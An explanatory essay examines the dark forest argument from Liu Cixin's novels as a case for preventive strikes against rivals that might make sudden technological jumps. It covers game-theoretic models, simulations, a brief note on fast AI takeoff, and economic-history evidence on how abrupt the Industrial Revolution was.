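# Sudden technological jumps as a reason to strike first, and the debate over fast and slow AI takeoff

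## What is the argument from sudden technological jumps?

A technological jump is a large gain in capability that arrives faster than others can respond to it. The argument from sudden technological jumps is that a rival's present weakness does not guarantee safety if the rival could make such a jump, so the best time to attack it is now, while it is still weak. Versions of the argument appear in writing on extraterrestrial life, in the study of war and in debates about advanced AI.

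The best-known version of the argument comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin. It is the second volume of the trilogy that begins with *The Three-Body Problem*, and Joel Martinsen's English translation appeared in 2015. The novel offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of alien civilisations in a universe with room for so many. In Liu's answer, they exist but keep silent because others destroy any civilisation that reveals itself. The idea also appears outside fiction. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen treatments of the underlying decision, Whitman Cobb (2021) read the trilogy in a US Air Force journal for what it might reveal about Chinese culture, and China Daily reports that international relations theorists discuss the idea widely.

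### From two axioms to a strike

*The Dark Forest* (Liu, 2015) introduces the argument in its prologue, through a conversation at a graveside. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist, meets Luo Ji, a former astronomer who now teaches sociology. She suggests that he start a new subject, "cosmic sociology", and build it from a few axioms, as Euclid built geometry. She thinks this is possible because distance hides the complex details inside each civilisation, just as it makes each star look like a point.

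Her first axiom is that survival is the primary need of a civilisation. Her second is that civilisations keep growing and expanding while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.

Together these axioms lead to competition, but not necessarily to killing on sight. Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, gives counterexamples in which civilisations satisfy both axioms and still live in peace, because they can verify each other's intentions or rely on an enforceable treaty. Ye tells Luo that he will need two further concepts, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, but she leaves without explaining either, so Luo has to work them out himself.

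A chain of suspicion starts when civilisation A finds civilisation B and cannot tell whether B is benevolent. A also cannot tell whether B thinks A is benevolent, or what B believes about A's opinion of B, and so on without end. People on Earth cut such chains short by talking, trading and watching one another for a while. This is much harder between stars. Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism* cites the distances and the likelihood that two civilisations would have very different biologies and societies. If they live 50 light-years apart, a question and its answer take a century. A peaceful message would prove little in any case, because a hostile civilisation could send the same one.

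Liu uses "technological explosion" to mean a civilisation's sudden and unpredictable leap in capability. Any civilisation might make one, however primitive it looks, so a strong civilisation has to treat a weak one as what Discover calls a "potential ticking time bomb".

A strong civilisation that has found a weak one can contact it, leave it alone or destroy it. Contact reveals the strong civilisation's position to someone whose intentions it cannot check, and leaving the weak one alone is risky because the gap in strength might close at any time, so destruction is the only option left. Luo pictures the universe as a forest full of armed hunters, each trying to move without a sound. When a hunter comes across any other life, "there's only one thing he can do: open fire and eliminate them" (quoted in Smith, 2024, *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*). Each civilisation should therefore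 stay hidden and destroy any other it finds. Luo uses this logic to stop the Trisolarans, aliens on their way to conquer Earth, by threatening to broadcast their location.

The deduction is less rigorous than its Euclidean form suggests. Smith points out that it assumes civilisations are naturally hidden from one another, which neither axiom mentions. It also assumes that strikes usually work. Liu's own advice is milder than Luo's conclusion, because he recommends caution but not striking first. In a postscript to the US edition of *The Three-Body Problem*, he asks readers to be kind to other humans, stay vigilant towards space and assume the worst about anyone who might live there.

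### Why the argument depends on the explosion

Without the technological explosion, most of the strikes would be unnecessary. Suppose a civilisation that can destroy stars finds one that has just invented the steam engine. The newcomer may be malevolent, and it may suspect its neighbour of malevolence, but this matters little while it can't do any harm. If it grows slowly, the stronger civilisation can watch and wait, with time to build defences, open talks or strike later with better information. Competition for matter might still give the stronger civilisation a motive for conquest, but it could take its time and would have no reason to shoot at first sight.

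When two civilisations are equally strong, each can already destroy the other, so the chain of suspicion can be dangerous on its own. The technological explosion extends the danger to every civilisation, including weak ones, which lose the one comfort of being weak, that stronger powers might not bother to attack them.

Because of the distances between civilisations, technological growth can satisfy the premise without being as fast as the word "explosion" suggests. Light from a civilisation 100 light-years away shows it as it was a century ago, and a strike launched today at nearly the speed of light would take about another century to arrive. The target would then be at least 200 years older than the civilisation the attacker observed. Over that time, which is about as long as Earth's industrial era so far, growth that seems gradual to the people living through it can add up to a jump from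 the attacker's point of view.

*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox (2025)* takes the point to an extreme. Humans went from hunting and gathering to launching the Voyager probes into interstellar space in roughly 10,000 years. A vessel heading for Earth so close to light speed that its clocks ran 10,000 times slower than Earth's would see all of that history pass in less than a year. With so little time to react, its crew would have good reason to hide or to send out machines that destroy possible enemies in advance.

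### The shrinking ages

Liu uses human history as evidence that civilisations can leap ahead. In the first novel, *The Three-Body Problem*, an adviser to the Trisolaran ruler explains why humans are frightening. Humans took more than a hundred thousand years to get from hunting and gathering to farming, a few thousand to get from farming to industry, and about two hundred to get from industry to the atomic age. They reached the information age a few decades later. The Trisolaran fleet needs four centuries to reach Earth, so if this pattern continued, it would meet a far stronger enemy than the one it set out to defeat. The Trisolarans therefore sabotage human science. In *The Dark Forest*, Luo makes the same point more briefly, saying that civilisation is thousands of years old but modern technology developed in only about three hundred.

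The novel's figures are roughly accurate. A textbook table from Macmillan dates the foraging era from 250,000 to 10,000 years ago, the farming era from then until 200 years ago, and the industrial era from 1800. Foraging lasted about 240,000 years, well above the novel's minimum, and farming lasted nearly 10,000, which is longer than "a few thousand" suggests. The industrial era began 145 years before the first atomic bombs in 1945. The three eras make up 96%, 4% and 0.08% of the 250,000 years.

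But the pattern depends on counting in calendar years. Macmillan also divides the roughly 80 billion people who have ever lived by era, with 12% in the foraging era, 68% in the farming era and 20% in the industrial era. Counted in lives, foraging was the shortest era and farming the longest. So part of the acceleration may have happened because there were more people to invent things, and an observer could have tracked population. This is a guess from one table, and the industrial era was still fast, but it suggests that a list of shrinking ages is better evidence that change was fast than that it was surprising. The list also covers only one civilisation, and the people who divided it into ages already knew what had happened.

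### Hiding without striking

One can accept most of this argument and still refuse to strike first. In *The Dark Forest Rule*, Yu (2015) introduced Liu's idea to readers of the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* using Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which people live under no common power and so have reason to fear one another. Yu then discussed how much scientific and technological levels matter in interstellar communication, and proposed a revised rule of using concealment to avoid unknown risks.

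The revision keeps Liu's conclusion that civilisations should hide but drops the conclusion that they should strike. According to Dam, Yu argues that this is partly because an attacker has to reckon with witnesses it has not detected. Fear of an unknown power is a reason to keep quiet, and a strike is likely to attract attention. Smith makes a similar distinction between Liu and earlier writers such as David Brin, who supposed that civilisations hide because there may be a few destroyers. A single destroyer is enough to make hiding sensible. Liu makes the stronger claim that it is rational for every civilisation to become a destroyer, which requires a reason to attack a civilisation that has done nothing yet.

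### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

Writers on the dark forest often call the strike "pre-emptive", but the word has a narrower meaning in the study of war. In a pre-emptive attack, one side strikes because it believes the other is about to attack, as when a general sees enemy crews fuelling their missiles and fires first. In a preventive attack, one side strikes now because it expects the other to be more dangerous later, as when a general bombs a half-built weapons factory.

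By these definitions, most dark forest strikes are preventive. The typical target is weak and may not know that its attacker exists, so it cannot be about to attack. In China Daily's account of the reasoning, planet A's leaders know nothing of planet B's motives, future decisions or capabilities, so they decide to destroy B "while they have the chance". The exception is when two civilisations have found each other and can each strike immediately. The chain of suspicion then gives them a motive for pre-emption, because each fears that the other is about to fire.

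The case for a pre-emptive attack rests on signs of what an enemy is doing now, such as troop movements or intercepted orders, while the case for a preventive attack rests on a forecast. Liu's strong civilisation has seen no hostile act, so its case for attacking depends on its belief about how quickly technology can grow.

Such beliefs can produce strategic instability, in which rivals have strong incentives to attack early even if none wants war. If a weak state might leap ahead, its stronger neighbour has a reason to attack before that happens. Because the weak state can foresee this preventive attack, it has a reason to pre-empt it by striking first if it ever gets the means.

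### Size, speed and foreseeability

The word "explosion" implies that a change is large, fast and surprising, but a change can be large without being fast, or fast without being a surprise. Suppose country A has a military strength of 100 and needs ten years to build a new defence. Country B starts at 10 and ends at 160, and it could get there in several ways.

| B's growth | Time from 10 to 160 | Discontinuity |
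|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 25 years | 100 years | None |
| Doubles every year, as it has for decades | 4 years | None |
| Doubles every 25 years, then grows sixteenfold in one year | 1 year | About 99 years |

Every row shows the same sixteenfold gain, but the speed differs by a factor of up to 100. A discontinuity is a sharp break above an existing trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, and only the last row contains one. In that row, B makes its sixteenfold gain in one year. Those four doublings would have taken 100 years at B's old pace, so B ends up about 99 years ahead of its trend. Doubling every year would also carry B past A, in a little over three years, but without a discontinuity.

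Whether A can foresee B's rise depends on what A knows as well as on the shape of B's growth. If A knows that B has doubled its strength every year for decades, A can project the growth forward and start preparing its defence long before B looks dangerous. If B has kept its figures secret, the same smooth growth comes as a shock. A sudden jump can also be predictable, as the sixteenfold rise would have been if B had openly ordered its new weapons from abroad for delivery on a known date.

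Liu's argument depends mainly on technological jumps happening without warning and faster than others can respond. A jump only has to be large enough for the weak civilisation to do fatal harm. If growth were smooth and predictable, a strong civilisation would only need to worry about neighbours nearing that level, and Ou reaches a similar result in a formal model. The ages in *The Three-Body Problem* support the claim that jumps are fast, but give much weaker support to the claim that nobody could have foreseen them. Foreseeable growth is not always reassuring either, since a declining power can use a forecast to decide how soon it must attack.

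A similar worry applies to AI. A company or state with a small lead might use its AI systems to speed up its own AI research, and within months gain an advantage that no rival could counter. This possibility is central to the debate over fast and slow takeoff. Rivals who expected such a jump would have a reason to sabotage or even attack the leader before it happened.

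## How much of the case for striking first depends on jumps?

Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* turns the novel's argument into a mathematical model, so we can remove the technological explosion and see how much of the case for striking first remains. Ou published it as a blog post in April 2026 and revised it heavily in September. Lean, a program that verifies proofs, has checked the mathematics, but no proof can show that the assumptions fit the real universe.

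The advice to hide doesn't depend on jumps, because even a few hostile civilisations are dangerous enough to justify it. The advice to strike is much easier to undermine, and how much it depends on jumps varies with how often strikes succeed.

### What the two axioms leave out

Verified intentions and enforceable treaties can each keep the peace between civilisations that satisfy both of Liu's axioms. Ou adds two more counterexamples. In one, defences are so good that a first strike never succeeds, so striking is worse than waiting if it involves any loss. In the other, the two sides deal with each other often, and each can answer a strike by striking in every later round. The prospect of losing future peace can deter both sides.

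Distance weakens this kind of deterrence but does not always remove it. Suppose a round of mutual restraint is worth 2 to each side, striking a restrained neighbour is worth 3 to the attacker, and a round in which both strike is worth 1 to each. By Ou's formula, restraint holds if each side values the next round at least half as much as the present one. For civilisations 50 light-years apart, a round takes a century, so they would have to discount the future by less than about 0.7% a year, which very patient civilisations might do.

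Ou adds five conditions to the axioms to derive the dark forest: no authority can enforce agreements, no message can prove good intentions, nothing travels faster than light, technological explosions are possible, and a first strike can sometimes improve the attacker's chance of survival. The equations do not use the axiom about finite matter. Competition for matter may well make civilisations more dangerous to each other, but that is an informal addition to the argument.

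### When striking beats waiting

The core of the model is a game between two civilisations that have located each other. Either can strike, and each strike destroys its target with probability q. If a strike fails, it reveals the attacker, and the target strikes back with the same probability of success.

Let r be the probability that the other side strikes. A civilisation that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds, which has probability rq. A civilisation that strikes first dies if its own strike fails and the return strike succeeds, which has probability (1 − q)q. Striking is therefore safer when rq is greater than (1 − q)q, or more simply when

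r > 1 − q.

If strikes succeed 80% of the time, waiting is safer until the risk of attack passes 20%. If they succeed 40% of the time, the threshold is 60%. The loss from the strike itself, K, raises the threshold by K/(qM), where M is the loss from extinction. When M is very large, this term is close to zero.

Even when survival is at stake, not every fear justifies striking. A civilisation that strikes also risks extinction, so extinction appears on both sides of the formula's comparison. However bad extinction is, the threshold for striking can't fall below 1 − q.

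The next step is to estimate r. Ou starts with p, the chance that the other side is hostile now, and γ (gamma), the chance that a civilisation which is not hostile now becomes a lethal threat before anyone can check. A check takes at least as long as light needs for the round trip. The other side is safe only if it escapes both descriptions, so the base threat is

π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ).

Here π denotes a probability. Jumps enter the model through γ, and setting γ to zero removes them. In the terms of war studies, p creates a motive for pre-emptive attack and γ creates a motive for preventive attack.

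The chain of suspicion can raise r above the base threat, because a peaceful civilisation may strike if it expects to be struck. In the first version of Ou's post, the chain always raised r to 100%. A base threat of 5%, for example, became 9.75% once each side allowed for the other's fear, then 14.3%, and so on. That result depended on a hidden assumption that some peaceful civilisations would strike with almost no provocation, which the September revision drops. If civilisations are alike, the chain stops immediately unless the threat exceeds 1 − q, in which case they all strike.

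### Risk dominance and the Hobbesian trap

An equilibrium is a combination of choices that neither side would want to change alone. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium in Ou's game as long as π is no greater than 1 − q. Mutual striking is also an equilibrium if a side loses little enough by striking, because neither side has a reason to wait for an attack that is sure to come. Both equilibria often exist together. Both sides would do better under restraint, but holding back is safe for each only if the other does the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and may each settle for a hare instead.

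One way to predict the outcome is to ask which choice is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better reply when the other side is equally likely to do either thing. Since the base threat π covers civilisations that strike regardless, the even odds apply only to the rest. The chance of an attack is then π + (1 − π)/2, or (1 + π)/2. Striking is risk-dominant when this exceeds 1 − q, which rearranges to

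q > (1 − π)/2.

A theorem Carlsson and van Damme published in 1993 is a reason to care about this condition. They proved that when each side sees the payoffs with a small error, both make the risk-dominant choice, even if the other equilibrium would be better for them.

This is how two sides can fall into a Hobbesian trap, in which mutual fear alone leads them to attack each other. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, begin with Hobbes's three causes of quarrel, which are competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. The trap requires only distrust, which Hobbes says makes people attack for safety.

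Striking is risk-dominant whenever q is above one half, even if π is zero, meaning that nobody is hostile or about to become a threat. Two peaceful civilisations with reliable weapons could destroy each other simply because neither is sure what the other will do. When q is above one half, jumps are therefore not what makes striking the safer bet, but they can still matter by taking away the option of mutual restraint.

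### Two worked cases

The table uses p = 0.05, a 5% chance that the other side is hostile now, and leaves out the cost of striking. It compares a world without jumps to one in which γ is 0.3, first with strikes that usually succeed and then with strikes that usually fail. The last column gives the share of peaceful civilisations that would have to strike before striking became the better choice for the rest.

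| q | γ | π | Threshold, 1 − q | Restraint an equilibrium? | Striking risk-dominant? | Tipping share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.2 | No | Yes | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.6 | Yes | No | 58% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | 40% |

With reliable weapons, jumps raise the base threat from 0.05 to 0.335, past the threshold of 0.2, so mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium. Even a civilisation that trusted every peaceful neighbour not to attack would do better to strike. But striking was risk-dominant even without jumps, so the situation was already dangerous.

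With unreliable weapons, jumps make striking risk-dominant, meaning it becomes the safer choice. Without jumps, q is 0.4, below the risk-dominance boundary of 0.475, so restraint is safer. Jumps lower the boundary to about 0.33, which is below q. Restraint is still an equilibrium because 0.335 is far below 0.6, but it is easier to upset, since 40% of peaceful civilisations could now tip the rest into striking, down from 58%.

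In both cases the change happens once γ passes about 16%. Ending mutual restraint altogether at q = 0.4 would take a γ of more than 58%. Luo Ji's argument in the novel requires only the possibility of an explosion, but in this model a bare possibility is not enough. A γ of 1% would change only the decimals in the table.

### Where the chance of a jump comes from

Ou treats technological growth as a steady trend plus a random term. Over the time it takes to check on a civilisation, its capability is multiplied by e^(gτ + ξ), where g is the growth rate, τ is the length of the wait, and ξ is a random amount with variance σ². If ξ averages zero, then

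γ ≤ σ²/c².

Here c is the gap, in natural logarithms, between the level at which a civilisation becomes lethal and the level it is expected to reach. The bound falls as growth becomes more predictable and as c increases.

If a civilisation is expected to still have only a hundredth of the lethal capability when the wait is over, its c is the logarithm of 100, about 4.6, so c² is about 21. If σ is 0.5, which means forecasts typically miss by a factor of about 1.6, γ can be at most 1.2%. For γ to reach the 0.3 used in the table, σ would have to be at least 2.5, which means forecasts would typically miss by a factor of 12 or more. Even this favours the case for striking, because the bound gives the highest possible γ, and the actual value may be much lower. If the errors follow a bell curve, a σ of 2.5 gives a γ of only about 3%.

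So a weak neighbour is dangerous here mainly because its growth is unpredictable. Fast growth on a steady trend is already part of the forecast. But if good luck can advance a civilisation only so far during the wait, one that starts low enough poses no threat, which would contradict Liu's claim that even the most primitive civilisation might leap ahead in time.

If a neighbour's expected growth takes it to the lethal level, c is zero, and the bound allows γ to be large even if nothing surprising happens. Over interstellar distances, even growth of 2% a year may be enough, since it compounds to more than a fiftyfold gain in 200 years. A strong civilisation facing such a neighbour has a preventive motive even without a technological explosion, because the wait is long and it can forecast the neighbour's growth well.

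### Able and willing

The base threat is meant to be the chance that the other side strikes regardless of what anyone else does, but γ is the chance that a peaceful civilisation becomes *able* to destroy others. Adding γ to the base threat therefore requires a large assumption, that every civilisation that gains this ability also wants to use it. Ou acknowledges that this is one reading of the technological explosion, and that the condition itself does not imply it.

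The rise in π depends heavily on the assumption that every civilisation that makes the jump is hostile. If only 5% of them were hostile, the same rate as for everyone else in the example, a γ of 0.3 would add an effective threat of only 0.015, and π would rise from 0.05 to about 0.064 instead of 0.335. Neither result in the table would change. For π to reach 0.2, more than half of the newly powerful civilisations would have to strike unprovoked.

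A newly powerful civilisation might strike out of fear even if it had no hostile aims, but the chain of suspicion already accounts for such strikes, and including them in γ as well would count them twice. A better defence is that strong civilisations may be more aggressive than weak ones, perhaps because they have less to lose from a fight. But that is a claim about motives, which evidence about the speed of technological change cannot settle.

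### What happens in a simulated forest

The two-player game leaves out a central part of the novel, that the strong find the weak, because both sides know about each other and have equally effective weapons. Ou also ran two simulations in which civilisations find each other at different times, and in one of these the civilisations also differ in strength.

The first has a hundred civilisations with inherited habits of broadcasting or hiding, and of striking or holding back. Survivors pass their habits on to the newcomers that replace the dead, and nobody's technology grows. With 10% of civilisations hostile and strikes succeeding 70% of the time, striking is risk-dominant by the formula above. Yet the share of peaceful civilisations with the habit of striking fell to 2% or less in every run, because discovery was rarely mutual. Most victims had not found their attacker and were no danger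 to it, so the attacker gained very little for the risks it took. Striking persisted only in a much harsher setting, where 30% of civilisations were hostile, 95% of strikes succeeded and no third party could see them.

In the second simulation, civilisations grow and make decisions. They appear at random times and places, in territory that no living civilisation holds. Each starts small, draws on resources that it shares with its neighbours, and becomes easier to find as it grows. At every step it has a small chance of a fivefold jump in capability. Strikes travel at the speed of light and succeed more often when the attacker is much stronger than its target. Civilisations begin believing that almost nobody strikes, and revise this belief when they see others destroyed. They make decisions using the model's formulas, which Ou extended to cover cases where civilisations differ in strength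 or only one has found the other. Ou ran each setting twelve times, for 3,000 steps a run.

In this world, civilisations that were not hostile struck first against a median of 36% of those they found. When Ou removed the jumps but kept ordinary growth, the figure fell to 18%. When capabilities were equal and fixed, nobody struck first. The share of newcomers that survived their first 100 steps rose from 13% to 87%, and about 160 civilisations were alive at a time instead of about 20.

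So jumps doubled the amount of striking. The peaceful result with fixed capabilities does not isolate the effect of jumps, because that setting also removes steady growth and differences in strength. Those differences clearly mattered, since peaceful civilisations struck 68% of the neighbours they found that were at most a fifth of their size, but only 1% of their equals and none that were larger.

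The attacker's small loss from using its weapons mattered even more than jumps. In the main setting, a strike lost the attacker 0.0005 of what it would lose from extinction. Raising that to 0.05 cut first strikes to a median of 1%, with jumps still in the model. Removing all the hostile civilisations left the figure at 37%. Strong civilisations attacked weak ones because they lost almost nothing by doing so and removed a future risk, even if it was small.

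It is also unclear from the medians how the jumps had their effect. They may have made strong civilisations more vulnerable to being overtaken, as Liu's argument would suggest. But a civilisation that has just grown fivefold is also surrounded by much smaller neighbours, which are easy to attack. The medians also depend on settings that Ou chose for illustration, including the size of the jump, so the fall from 36% to 18% is not an estimate of how much jumps would matter elsewhere.

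### Traps that need no jump

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue for a similar danger on different grounds. They discuss Active SETI, the practice of sending messages to possible alien civilisations, and begin from the philosophy of language. On the view they adopt, an expression gets its meaning from how speakers use it in a context. People can learn an unknown language, but only by interacting with its speakers and seeing what they do as they speak. Radio signals between stars come without a shared context, and replies take too long for useful interaction. Two civilisations could therefore exchange signals without ever understanding each other.

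This is a deeper failure of communication than the one in Ou's model, where a civilisation may understand a peaceful message and still have no reason to believe it, but the result is much the same. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that without communication, both sides may fall into a Hobbesian trap, in which fear drives them to the risk-dominant strategy and possibly to mutual destruction. They conclude that contact is an underestimated existential risk and that spreading the location of an alien civilisation would be dangerous.

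The game behind this comes from the Cold War. Dam describes it as a game between the United States and the Soviet Union in which war is risk-dominant. The paper then applies it to first contact by an argument in words, but Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis say the conclusion that humans ought to strike first "might be premature".

The argument also relies on weapons. In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) summarise it as saying that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could easily build something capable of doing great damage to another. That corresponds to a high q in Ou's model, and when q is above one half, the trap can occur even if γ is zero. Failed communication and powerful weapons are enough to cause it, without any growth, sudden or gradual, on either side.

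Kuusela and Roy built their own simulation of what happens when one side does grow. Technology in their model follows a smooth S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. They put a strong civilisation next to a weaker one that might overtake it, and varied how likely the strong one thought this was. When attacking carried no penalty, the strong civilisation always attacked. They then gave both sides a moral reluctance to attack, modelled as a penalty equal to a tenth of the loss from their own destruction. As long as the strong civilisation treated its neighbour as rational and knew the neighbour shared this reluctance, it never attacked.

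This changed when each side thought there was an even chance that the other was selfish. The strong civilisation then attacked in up to 23% of trials, despite its reluctance. The margin of error was nearly 25 percentage points, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rate. The strong civilisation never attacked when it thought that being overtaken was unlikely, and it attacked most often when it was nearly sure that it would be overtaken. In Liu's forest, the strong strike because they cannot tell whether the weak will leap ahead. In these trials, a steady and predictable rise was enough to prompt an attack.

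## How sudden was the Industrial Revolution, and did it have to come when it did?

The Industrial Revolution turned Britain from a country of farms and workshops into one of factories and coal-fired engines. It is the most striking step in the novel's list of ever-shorter ages, and the obvious place to look for the kind of leap that Liu's argument depends on.

Anyone who uses the Industrial Revolution this way is making two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the change was abrupt, which would leave a neighbour little time to respond. The second is that its timing was accidental, so two otherwise similar societies might industrialise centuries or even millennia apart, and nobody watching the slower one could predict when it would do so.

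### The old figures and the new ones

For about two decades, the standard figures for British growth came from a 1962 book by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, and they showed something close to a jump. Using them, Charles Feinstein estimated in 1981 that output grew by 1.1% a year from 1761 to 1800 and by 2.7% a year from 1801 to 1830. He also estimated that growth in total factor productivity rose from 0.2% to 1.3% a year. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given quantity of inputs such as labour and capital, and economists use it as a rough measure of technology.

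These numbers were too high. Deane and Cole had converted money incomes into real output with an unsuitable price index. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry and van Leeuwen, 2010) explains a different flaw in Walther Hoffmann's older index of industrial production. Hoffmann had data for only 56% of industry and filled the gap by scaling up every industry in the sample. This roughly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which overstated growth because cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, while most industries grew by 40% to 200%.

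Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley independently spotted the flaw in the 1980s and corrected it by scaling up only the slower industries. Broadberry and van Leeuwen later built annual estimates from records such as crop yields, bar iron and new book titles. Their estimates broadly agree with Crafts and Harley's over the long run.

Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, compares old and new estimates of growth. For 1800 to 1830, the new estimates lower output growth from 2.7% to 1.62% a year and productivity growth from 1.3% to 0.19%. Growth still sped up, but in stages. Output grew by 0.85% a year between 1760 and 1780, by 1.48% between 1780 and 1800, and by 2.36% between 1830 and 1856. Productivity growth passed 1% a year only after 1856. Crafts describes "a slow acceleration of growth and no Rostovian take off", a reference to the economist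 W. W. Rostow's idea that countries industrialise in a burst of two or three decades.

Even steam was slow to raise productivity. Crafts estimates that it added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, because the new machines affected only a small part of the economy. But a national growth rate can barely change while one industry is transformed, and a rival may have more to fear from that industry than from the country's average growth.

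A later correction raised the 1980s revisionists' estimate of how fast output per industrial worker grew. Crafts's *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution* takes account of evidence that Britain was already more industrialised in the mid-eighteenth century than economists had assumed. If industry started with more workers, it added fewer afterwards, so each worker's output must have grown faster. That growth was still slower than older writers had claimed, and the correction places part of industrialisation before the revolution supposedly began.

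### How long did it take?

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) go back much further in *When Did Growth Begin?*, using England's unusually good records of wages and population. If the amount of land is fixed and techniques don't improve, more workers means lower wages. Plague halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Productivity can't have grown much in between, or wages would have been higher. During the seventeenth century, however, England began to support more people at higher wages.

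Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a *decade* from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. They estimated the date of the 1600 break from the data but fixed the 1810 break in advance. Gregory Clark's rival series shows no net productivity gain between the fifteenth century and the mid-nineteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to an error in the best-known version of Clark's series and partly to differences in data and method.

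The modest 5% figure also depends on what counts as productivity. Before steam, most energy came from people, animals and firewood, all of which needed land. Coal removed that limit, and Bouscasse and colleagues classify much of the resulting growth as structural change. When they instead hold the importance of land constant, productivity growth rises from 3% a decade before 1810 to 16% a decade afterwards. A nervous neighbouring country would have no reason to care how economists classify the growth. Energy use in England and Wales rose from 517 petajoules in 1800 to 1,835 in 1850, doubling about every 27 years.

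In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (2017), Crafts and Mills fit straight trend lines to the annual figures that Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors published in 2015. Output per person grew by 0.03% a year until 1663, 0.84% until 1707, 0.27% until 1822 and 1.03% after that. They chose the dates by eye but checked that nearby dates fitted less well.

The table measures the transition from the first clear acceleration until growth reached its new pace. Feinstein's figures are averages over long periods, so his row uses the midpoint of each period.

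| Account | Measure | Acceleration begins | New pace reached | Length in decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein, using the old figures | Output | About 1780 | About 1815 | 3 to 4 |
| Crafts | Output | 1780 | 1830 | 5 |
| Crafts | Productivity | 1780 | 1856 | Nearly 8 |
| Crafts and Mills | Output per person | 1663 | 1822 | 16 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues | Productivity | 1600 | 1810 | 21 |

The longer estimates include a slow early phase. On the trend that Crafts and Mills fitted, output per person doubled between 1663 and 1822, then doubled again in only 67 years. Growth sped up, but output did not jump. A year of growth after 1822 equalled nearly four years at the previous rate, so a decade equalled 38. A rival that kept growing at the old rate would have fallen decades behind, but it would have had years to notice.

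How reassuring the revised figures are depends on how quickly a rival can respond. They considerably weaken the case for abruptness among neighbours on Earth, but hardly at all in Liu's dark forest. Britain's European neighbours had time to send visitors, buy machines and hire away engineers. A civilisation 100 light-years away, with a delay of about 200 years, would not have had that chance. At the growth rates in Crafts, British output rose about tenfold between 1700 and 1873, a shorter period than that delay.

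A gradual change can still be hard to foresee. In 1798, Thomas Malthus published his argument that population growth tends to cancel out gains in living standards. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity had begun to rise almost two centuries earlier. A foreign visitor could have checked real wages, but they stagnated through most of the eighteenth century because the population was growing so fast. Even with complete hindsight, economists were wrong by a factor of seven about how quickly productivity grew.

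### Was the timing an accident?

Kenneth Pomeranz made the best-known case that the Industrial Revolution was an accident in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He argued that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until well into the eighteenth century. In his account, England then pulled ahead because it happened to have coal near its industries and could use land in the Americas for cotton, sugar and timber. On this view, the revolution might have come much later or somewhere else if the geology had been different.

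Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so machines that burned coal to save labour were profitable in Britain even when they were still crude. The same machines would have lost money in most other countries until engineers had improved them. On this account, the timing depended on whatever set those prices, and some of the causes look accidental, such as the Black Death. Crafts and Mills estimate that the plague raised English output per person by about 40% in the long term, and they cite work by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth that treats such high incomes as a basis for the later take-off. The plague also struck many countries that did not industrialise first, so it can't be the whole explanation.

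In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Joel Mokyr explains the Industrial Revolution by a change in ideas. Between about 1500 and 1700, educated Europeans came to believe that studying nature could make life better, and because the continent was divided into rival states, no single ruler could silence them. His account doesn't fit neatly on either side of the debate, since the change took two centuries but Mokyr does not think it had to happen.

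The evidence for a long build-up has become stronger since Pomeranz wrote. According to Crafts and Mills, quantitative historians have rejected the claim that China kept level for so long, and Broadberry and co-authors estimate that it was behind England by 1570. Coal supplied half the energy used in England and Wales by 1700, decades before James Watt improved the steam engine. If productivity growth began around 1600, its causes must be older than the political reforms of the late seventeenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest printing and literacy, the Reformation, the decline of feudalism and the expansion of trade. An accident may still have started the build-up, but it can't have been a lucky invention in the 1760s.

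A long build-up doesn't make the outcome inevitable. Ancient Greece, Rome, Song China, the Islamic world and the Dutch Republic all had long periods of growth that eventually faded. Bouscasse and colleagues find that we should expect this pattern in an economy that depends on land. In their model, productivity growth of 3% a decade is enough to double real wages in the long run, and when it stops, wages take centuries to sink back. An observer in 1700 who saw only that England was getting richer would have had several precedents for expecting the growth to stop. But so many promising starts could also be a reason to think that some society was likely to succeed eventually, and that only the date and place were open.

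### Six hard steps and one history

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, tries to put numbers on how unlikely the revolution was. The method comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, who used it to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in Earth's history. Suppose that an outcome requires k steps in a row, and that each is so hard that it would normally take far longer than the time available. The probability of having completed them all by time t is then roughly

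P(t) ∝ t^k.

The more hard steps a process requires, the more likely it is that success, if it comes at all, comes near the end of the available time. Naudé argues that the Industrial Revolution needed at least six: a large population, enough knowledge and skill, a shift to smaller and better-educated families, institutions that reward investment, a culture of applying science, and affordable energy.

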